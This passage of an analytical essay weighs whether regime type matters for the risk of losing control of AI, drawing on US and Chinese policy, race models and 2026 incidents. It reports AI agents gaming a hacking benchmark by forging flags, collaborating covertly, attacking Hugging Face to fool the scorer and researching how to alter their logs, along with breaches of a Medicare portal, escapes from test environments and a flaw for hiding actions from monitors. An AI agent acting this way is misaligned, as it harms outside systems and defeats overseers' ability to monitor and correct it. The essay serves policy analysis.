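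ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* also describes technical research as still growing, but says that independent safety work has "basically no money". Outside an underfunded doctoral track, China has only a handful of AI safety jobs. The writer met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, and blames the shortage mainly on a lack of funding, not a lack of concern. So the first step of the effective altruists' argument still holds, but is weaker than in 2023.

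If an autocracy's leadership decided that AI safety was urgent, it could fund institutes and thousands of posts within a year or two, though training experienced researchers would take longer. Funding critics would be much harder. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes' count, and one or two of them could pay for a whole field, but the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the Party's leadership. Researchers who depend on the state for their salaries can still find and report a flaw in a model, but they are in a poor position to campaign against a project that the state has decided to continue.

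## The view that regime type matters less than the race and the people in charge

The third view, unlike the first two, is that the leading country's political system makes little difference to the risk of losing control once you know how close the race is, who inside the country controls the AI systems, and how hard those systems are to align. On this view, whether the state is democratic or authoritarian, a careful developer with a long lead would be fairly safe and a careless one with rivals close behind would be dangerous.

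Much of the evidence for this view comes from the United States, a democracy with independent courts and a free press. In 2026 it led in AI, and the most serious known cases of AI agents escaping their developers' control happened there.

### The race, the people and the difficulty of alignment

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effect of a close race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper. Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which equals the chance that its AI is safe. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. Each team's enmity towards its rival ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

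The trailing team can overtake the leader only by being less cautious, by more than the size of the lead. This is worthwhile if it hates losing enough. The leader's caution can be as high as its lead divided by the rival's enmity before the rival gains from taking that risk. With a lead of 0.3 and a rival enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a caution of 0.6. If the rival's enmity is 1, that maximum falls to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

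That formula includes the rival's enmity toward the leader but not the leader's political system. If China led, the enmity that mattered would be America's, and many Americans would dread a Chinese victory because China is an autocracy. They would have more reason to cut corners than if Britain were ahead. So regime type could raise the risk by frightening the other side, even if it had no effect on how the leader behaved. The model also leaves out bargaining, which could lower the enmity, and Trump and Xi met in November 2026.

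The people in charge can differ a great deal within one political system. In the United States, company executives decide how many agents to run, for how long and with which safeguards. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that most American AI companies have lobbied against regulation, while Anthropic is one of the few that have encouraged some government involvement.

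Policy can also change sharply under a single president. According to the law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine leading models before release. By the end of September he was endorsing corporate "self-policing". The constitution was the same in both months, so it can't explain the change. But the constitution does affect who becomes president and how the country can remove him, and that may matter more over ten years than over four months.

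Regime type can affect whether people keep control of AI only if alignment is hard enough to require care but not so hard that care can't help. If alignment is easy, even a careless government will probably be fine. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

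### What developers see from the front

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates why Chinese engineers' relative calm about runaway AI says little about how they would act in the lead.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some of the exercises were impossible, which their designers had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next:

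- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed that they all shared a server for installing software.
- They turned the server into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.
- Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly concluded that the scoring system would read their logs and fail them for cheating.
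- About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Some also researched ways to alter their own logs.

A developer needs strong models and a lot of computing power to see this kind of behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible. A Chinese company with weaker models and a small fraction of the chips would probably not have seen the same behaviour, however worried or relaxed its staff were.

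The Hugging Face attack surprised even specialists. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls it "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. Within two months of the attack, Amodei called for a slowdown, though he sees little point in having slowed down in 2023. Anyone who judged American developers in 2024 by their willingness to pause would have been wrong about at least some of them.

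The leader's agents may misbehave first, but the leader may not notice or understand the extent of it. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff running the tests. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents used the shared server so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated the outage and locked down the software without understanding the scale of the problem.

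Followers can also read about what happened. Chinese developers have had METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own account since August, so their calm now is somewhat better evidence than their calm in June. It is still weaker evidence than calm after first-hand experience would be, since developers can easily blame another company's accident on that company's carelessness.

### What the American companies disclosed

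OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face but quick to admit it. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

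Its handling of a smaller incident in Australia was much worse. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found in a review of billions of past agent runs.
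- On 10 September, four weeks later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- Staff at the agency first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The harm was minor, since the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted more facts before contacting those affected. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never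 have come to light without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of identifying its own agents, but took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia. The Hugging Face attack was more serious, which may explain part of the difference. But Hugging Face had also already gone public, whereas Services Australia did not know anything had happened. A company with no legal duty to report is likely to move faster when somebody else already knows, and that would be as true of a Chinese company as of an American one.

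The outside investigation was also voluntary, and OpenAI set its terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices, the only place they could read the logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period up to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the logs, and it warns that those models were often unreliable.

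METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and removed nothing important without a note saying so. It also admits that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times, in an article The Indian Express also carried, that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. So the public learned a good deal about how the agents behaved but much less about how well OpenAI had repaired the damage.

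### How far the Americans held back

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

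These pauses were real restraint, and OpenAI presumably lost time to them. But they were short, they came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

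Agents may be getting harder to contain through care. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent more escapes. Still, some of the mistakes at OpenAI were ordinary. The agents used Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet and a server that did not separate its users. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Care can therefore still help contain the agents of 2026, so the choices of whoever leads still matter.

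The federal government did less than the companies. Axios reported in September that Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. That amounts to claiming that the person in charge matters more than the rules, which an autocrat could also claim. His response also means that developers can see a danger first-hand and raise the alarm but still fail to persuade their own government to act, so leading in AI may do more to change developers' minds than officials'.

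On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists its four layers of control: the company's monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. None of the layers involves telling the public about a failure. The first deadlines came only in December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed that month to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to meet by the end of January.

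Existing law may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation that will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The commission doesn't need the companies' consent to do this. But it is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and an AI agent can escape without anyone having deceived a customer.

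### Tools of repression in six countries

A study of surveillance and targeting systems gives the third view some support from outside the United States. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six AI systems:

- number-plate cameras made by the company Flock Safety in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam
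- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
- a policing platform in Xinjiang, China, that collects data on the Uyghur minority
- Sfera, a facial recognition payment system on the Moscow metro, which police have also used to detain protesters

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier. They found the same kinds of feature in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected significant differences. American police, for instance, must log their reason for searching the number-plate data, but their entries are often so vague that audits are useless. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services.

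The study is about repression, and all six systems could work exactly as their operators wished. It bears on loss of control mainly through its evidence on human oversight. According to press investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target that Lavender suggested. Staff who approve an AI agent's actions could come to check them just as briefly in any country.

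The study by Sania and colleagues is also weaker evidence against the importance of regime type than its main finding suggests. It covers only six systems, all chosen because they already did surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English. The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that might prevent them for later work. Even so, their results hint at a difference between regimes. The only system that officials formally dismantled was Amsterdam's, after a series of audits found bias. Information about oversight was scarcest for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli military systems. Democracies may be more likely to notice problems with their tools, even if they build similar ones.

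### Why outsiders know about the American failures

People who think regime type matters can fairly reply that the American record looks bad partly because outsiders can see it. Hugging Face was free to announce the break-in and later published a technical account with lines of its code. OpenAI staff described the attack at a security conference. Journalists criticised the limits on METR's investigation, as did one of the organisations that took part in it. Australians know how long the Medicare warning took to move through their government because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released almost 100 pages. Nothing comparable has come out of China, but outsiders can't tell whether a country has had no incidents or has published none, so a count of known incidents can't show which country is more careful.

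Much of the disclosure was optional, which weakens this reply. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. If OpenAI's executives had kept quiet about the Medicare portal, Australia might never have found out. To that extent, the third view is right that a lot depended on the people in charge. But outside scrutiny made silence riskier for those executives than it would be for executives in China.

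Victims of a Chinese accident could also speak up if they were abroad. Hugging Face would have announced the break-in whoever was behind it. Tracing an attack is harder, and OpenAI traced this one from its own records. By October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A Chinese developer could find the same kind of evidence in its logs, but it would send warnings only if its managers, and probably officials, allowed it.

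Disclosure has so far done less to encourage restraint. Members of Congress have proposed bills on independent oversight and on shutting down dangerous models, and Australia has considered mandatory reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome.

The countries behind the leader may benefit most from disclosure. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and AISI estimates the lag in hacking skills at only four to seven months. Other developers therefore have a few months to learn from the leader's accidents before their own agents can do the same things. If a Chinese developer were in the lead and hid an accident like the one in July, its rivals would probably run similar tests with the same gaps in their monitoring.

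## What Beijing says and does about loss of control

Outsiders see little of what happens inside Chinese laboratories, but Chinese officials now publish a good deal about losing control of AI. These documents carry very different weight. Officials can learn the leadership's priorities from a speech by Xi Jinping, but the speech places no duty on companies. Laws and regulations bind companies and carry penalties. Most Chinese documents on loss of control rank below both. They are voluntary frameworks, guidelines, think-tank papers and articles in Party journals, which show what an official can safely write and sometimes what regulators will demand a year or two later.

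Two Chinese words make these documents harder to interpret. *Anquan* means both safety and security. *Kekong*, "controllable", can describe a machine that obeys its operator or a technology that China can make without foreign suppliers. An official who asks for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI might mean an agent that can't escape, a chatbot that keeps to the official line, or a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

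### From a slogan to a scenario

Xi used that phrase at a Politburo study session in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In 2021 an official expert committee wrote in its ethical norms that AI must always remain under human control, and the Chinese government repeated the line in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. So the idea is not a recent import from Silicon Valley. But the slogan is too general to show what anyone in Beijing expected to go wrong.

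A standards committee known as TC260 gave Beijing's first detailed answer on loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 9 September 2024 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #17*). The committee could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

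TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment treats it as evidence of how Chinese policy experts think and as a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

In January 2025 a much more senior official, Ding Xuexiang, took up the subject at Davos. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and is China's top official for science and technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, he called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't confidently use the accelerator. He was speaking to foreign business leaders, and the danger he described was the race,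 not a runaway system. His comparison presents safety as a way to go faster, as Chinese officials still usually do.

The following month the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, revised the national emergency plan to cover AI safety alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan outranks the framework because it instructs officials at every level of government, but it deals with AI only briefly. TC260 added some detail in September 2025 with guidelines on how to classify and respond to AI incidents. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that these do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. An official could use them to deal with a data leak, but they would be much less help if an agent copied itself onto foreign servers.

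China also launched the AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it has mainly represented China abroad and brought Chinese experts together. Carnegie found it ill-equipped to test the most advanced models, whereas Britain's AISI has its own testers.

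TC260 published the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025, explaining that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in the year since the first (Jiang, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, 2025). The scenario now starts with a warning, quoted in Mint, that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", which would let it acquire resources, replicate and become self-aware. A sudden leap would leave officials little time to write rules after the first signs of trouble, so the change gives them a reason to prepare earlier.

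The committee also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained this as a guard against risks to human survival. The second version grades AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A very capable model could therefore, in principle, be graded high-risk even in an ordinary application.

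Both versions make self-awareness part of the scenario, which is a weakness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to fool a scoring system, and self-awareness isn't needed to explain that. A regulator who waited for signs of self-awareness would miss this kind of failure.

Binding law changed much less over the same period. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, and the legislature's plans suggested no hurry to pass a general AI law. Lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new duties for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC issued rules on generative AI, then held back from further binding rules and relied on the yearly framework for influence instead.

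### Agents, Xi's speech and the Party's journals

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer than any earlier document to addressing the hypothetical agent that rents servers abroad. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

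That last demand is hard to meet when agents take thousands of steps on their own. The guidelines rank below regulations, but Chinese companies have good reason to follow the CAC's advice because it also decides whether they can offer chatbots to the public.

TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the 11 threats the report covers are near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on how much an agent may do alone and ways for people to step in. It is research that may feed into later standards. By contrast, regulators have banned AI companions for minors through a regulation with legal force. They can evidently write binding AI rules quickly when the harm is familiar and the affected products matter little to national power.

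Xi himself addressed loss of control in July, and no Chinese statement on the subject carries more authority. On July 8, he told a national meeting of scientists that AI was increasingly showing its "double-edged sword" effect. On July 17, he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time. He said there that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to watch for risks both within the technology and from its use.

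The wording was old, however, and Xi did not describe how people might lose control. Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained to Party members what he had meant by making AI "run both fast and steadily". It lists biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data as risks, but not AI that acts against its operators' wishes. An official who relied on this commentary would probably have focused on problems such as unfair recommendation systems.

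The Party's theory journals published differing views that summer. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, that panic about machines replacing humans was a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He argued that AI was an extension of human abilities, not an independent mind. In July, Wen Ping argued in *Qiushi* that technology must always remain a human tool. Wen feared that people would surrender their judgement to algorithms that distribute information, resources and opportunities and that the public can neither understand nor challenge. That would also be a loss of control, but the machines in Wen's account do what their owners want.

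Within days of OpenAI admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Zhong Yan published an article on *Qiushi*'s website whose title asks who should take the blame for AI that may slip out of control. Zhong compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the window and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong also argues that an AI's behavior can still be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a path its designers never imagined. This matters in China, which regulates chatbots mainly by what they say.

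Zhong reports Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and gives the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, but concludes that more and more people see the risk as real. Zhong blames American policy, calling it too market-driven and too little concerned with safety, and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. The article is good on the technical details but weaker as a guide to Chinese behaviour, because the accident was American and the Party lost nothing by criticising it.

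On 14 September TC260 published the third version of its framework. According to Mint, the regulator now describes AI as increasingly capable of doing tasks on people's behalf, interacting with the physical world and engaging in deception. The first two versions were about a future AI that might escape human control, whereas this passage is about abilities that current systems are acquiring. Of these, deception would do the most to undermine the checks in the May guidelines, because a developer can't block behaviour that an agent hides.

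*Qiushi* printed its warning about an "intelligence explosion" and human survival on 16 November. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, so its editors are unlikely to print a warning they expect the leadership to dislike, but they also print ideas that never become policy.

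### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi and Trump discussed AI three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026). The incident channel is the most practical result of the three meetings. If a Chinese laboratory found that its agents had broken into an American company, it would have an official route for a warning, provided its managers and the government chose to use it.

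The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of the guardrails or said when the two governments would negotiate them. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, as Xi and Joe Biden had agreed to do for nuclear weapons in 2024.

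The evidence for this promise is Bessent's own account. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese account, from the news agency Xinhua, is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes its statement that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control".

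Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so Xi had little to lose by agreeing to guardrails. Xi's position also suits China's interests. At the Shanghai conference, he had combined his remarks on human control with an attack on countries that stretch the idea of national security, by which he meant American limits on chip exports. He might have said all this because he sincerely feared runaway AI or because he mainly wanted more chips. The talks would be better evidence of sincere concern if China made a concession, such as letting foreign testers examine its most advanced models before release.

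### Officials who put development first

Chinese officials and advisers have also argued for giving loss of control a low priority. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank published a comprehensive report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank accepted that people might lose control of AI as capable as humans, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. Many Western researchers shared that judgement. The report predates the Hugging Face attack, so the think tank might rank the risk higher now.

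Chinese officials sent mixed messages about AI risk over two days in September 2026. On Sunday the 13th, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his list of AI's dangers in an article that also called AI the main field of rivalry with the United States. On Monday, TC260 released the framework with its passage on deception, and a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook.

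The spokesman's remark is weaker evidence of indifference than it sounds. He was replying to Amodei, who had just proposed that American companies slow down while Washington kept advanced chips out of China. Any Chinese government would reject that proposal, however much it feared losing control of AI. Chen's article is more revealing because he was writing for a Chinese audience. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

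Others in the security establishment want faster lawmaking. Fu Xiaoqiang heads a think tank with ties to the state security ministry. In late November he wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, that institutions were lagging behind technology. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he called for quicker legislation on AI and a national network that would use AI to detect threats. But the dangers he described were deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. The network he proposed would also give AI a larger role in state security.

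Two state advisers made the fullest case against slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gong Ke, who runs a state institute for AI strategy, said that AI was an engineering system built by people, not a force of nature. He compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by the Russian site 72news.ru. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but aviation regulators ground aircraft they don't trust, and China has no comparable procedure for an AI model that might escape.

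Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that development came first. The Russian site sia.ru reports that he made one exception, saying regulators should restrict systems that could change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set. Agents at OpenAI have already gone beyond such limits, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British AISI test environment. Gao presumably meant the exception to be narrow, but applied strictly, it would require restricting many of the leading agents, some of them Chinese.

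### What Chinese developers do

Chinese developers have become more ambitious and somewhat more careful. In July, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". According to jacquesthibs, Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

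Tang also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance". Mint reports that this includes billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions, which developers still understand poorly. So far this is only an announcement to staff, but if Z.AI spends that much, it would greatly increase funding for a field that has almost none. The order of work also matters, because this research protects people only if it keeps up with the models, and a self-improvement project is meant to make them change faster.

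Other Chinese companies have made smaller moves, which Concordia AI followed in its briefs during the autumn:

- Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages and not all at once.
- ByteDance set up a new safety department.
- DeepSeek worked on reward hacking by its agents.
- Moonshot limited the help that Kimi gives with offensive hacking.

DeepSeek's work bears most directly on loss of control, since reward hacking led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Moonshot's limits protect against human misuse. Staged release can help with both loss of control and misuse, because a developer that sees a problem in the first weeks can still keep the weights private.

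Concordia's monitoring of leading models allows some comparison over time. Developers test their own models in different ways and nobody checks most of the results, so Concordia designed a platform that covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform tracks the risks of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia expresses the results as risk indices, which rise when models gain dangerous abilities faster than their developers make them safe.

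Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after launching the second version of the platform, Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results cover American as well as Chinese models, so they do not show that Chinese developers are worse. An index has no natural unit, so a severalfold rise doesn't mean that a disaster has become several times more likely. The earlier finding is more useful for judging who would lose control. Customers and regulators complain when a company's chatbot explains how to make a weapon, but few customers would notice a model that behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching.

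Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. In 2024 Z.AI signed those that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul, and later that year 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set. Such promises may not hold under pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. Chinese developers had made fewer pledges in the first place. The institute's reviewers gave no company better than C- for its preparations against existential risk.

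### Whether the words have cost anything

A government or company that takes a danger seriously will sooner or later give something up because of it. OpenAI gave up weeks of training in August and September. No Chinese developer is known to have paused training, delayed a model or withdrawn one because it might escape control. The only visible losses so far are small. Z.AI may have lost some early customers by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot may have lost a few security firms as customers because of its limits on hacking.

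Beijing can make AI developers accept expensive rules. It requires companies to test and register their chatbots before public release, mainly to check that the answers are politically acceptable, and developers bear the expense. It has not yet demanded anything similar for loss of control. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so an official whose main fear was escape would probably restrict them first. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi instead urged other countries in July to embrace the opportunities of open-source AI. Concordia concludes that the export controls on AI that China introduced in the autumn do not end the release of open weights.

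Beijing's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos, a system that automatically finds security flaws in software, is the best example so far of what alarm about AI has led it to do. According to Mint, the alarmed government pushed Chinese companies to match the system, and in August Z.AI claimed that it had. In this case, fear of a dangerous AI capability in foreign hands made Chinese developers go faster, though American officials would probably have responded the same way.

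Some Americans expect that to change. A November opinion article in *The New York Times* predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so American researchers who fear a slowdown need only wait. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* ridiculed this as fiction. The ridicule is weak evidence against the prediction, since a state tabloid would probably have defended Ant Group's prospects a month before regulators stopped its share sale. That history and the November *Qiushi* article give the prediction some support, although the race with the United States would give Beijing much more to lose from a clampdown on AI.

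Legislation may provide the next real evidence of how seriously Beijing takes loss of control. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law, and by October Concordia was reporting on new drafts by Chinese legal experts. TC260's framework already includes a loss-of-control scenario, and the agent guidelines contain some of the technical requirements a law could use. A law that required developers to test for loss of control before release, and let a regulator reject models that failed, would slow Chinese companies down. If the final text limits its binding duties to content, data and fraud, the warnings in *Qiushi* will have had little effect on the people writing the rules.

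## Whether news of a dangerous AI failure would reach the leadership

An AI law would help Beijing stop a dangerous system only if someone told Beijing about the danger. In the hypothetical case of the agent on rented servers, the engineer who noticed the bills would have to admit that her company had lost track of its own software, and her manager would have to repeat this to people with more power to punish him. Feared rulers have trouble getting honest reports about almost anything, and social scientists have studied this problem most closely in autocracies.

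### What people hide from a feared ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) pointed out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out what his subjects really think. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so he learns less as their fear grows. Wintrobe concludes that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows.

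*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern example of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd that Party officials had assembled for him in Bucharest. He expected cheers but was jeered, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

Gehlbach and colleagues show with a formal model that repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure. It leaves him worse informed, but it also makes a crackdown cheaper, because the police are already on the payroll. In the model, a popular ruler always gets public support, and an unpopular one is more likely to get it when repression is higher. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would get public support 10% of the time, receiving it raises the chance that he is popular to 81%. If an unpopular ruler would get it 90% of the time,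 receiving it raises that chance to only 32%. In the second case the ruler learns almost nothing from public support, but if he knows this, he can send out the police anyway. He is in most danger at moderate levels of repression, when he still trusts public support enough to risk not sending them.

The same calculation applies when no accidents are reported. Say a laboratory has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the staff would hide a fifth of such failures, a year without reports lowers the chance that one happened to about 2%. If they would hide four-fifths, the chance falls only to about 8%. A leader who understood this would inspect laboratories without waiting for a report. Precautions are riskier in AI than in policing, though, because an unnecessary halt could hand the lead to a rival.

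Wintrobe was writing about loyalty, and a technical failure is not in itself disloyal. Rulers also have good reason to want to hear about one. But although rulers need good information to govern, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that they almost always end up in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. The dictator's information problem covers this wider difficulty, including an official's decision about whether to pass on bad news.

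### One official's choice

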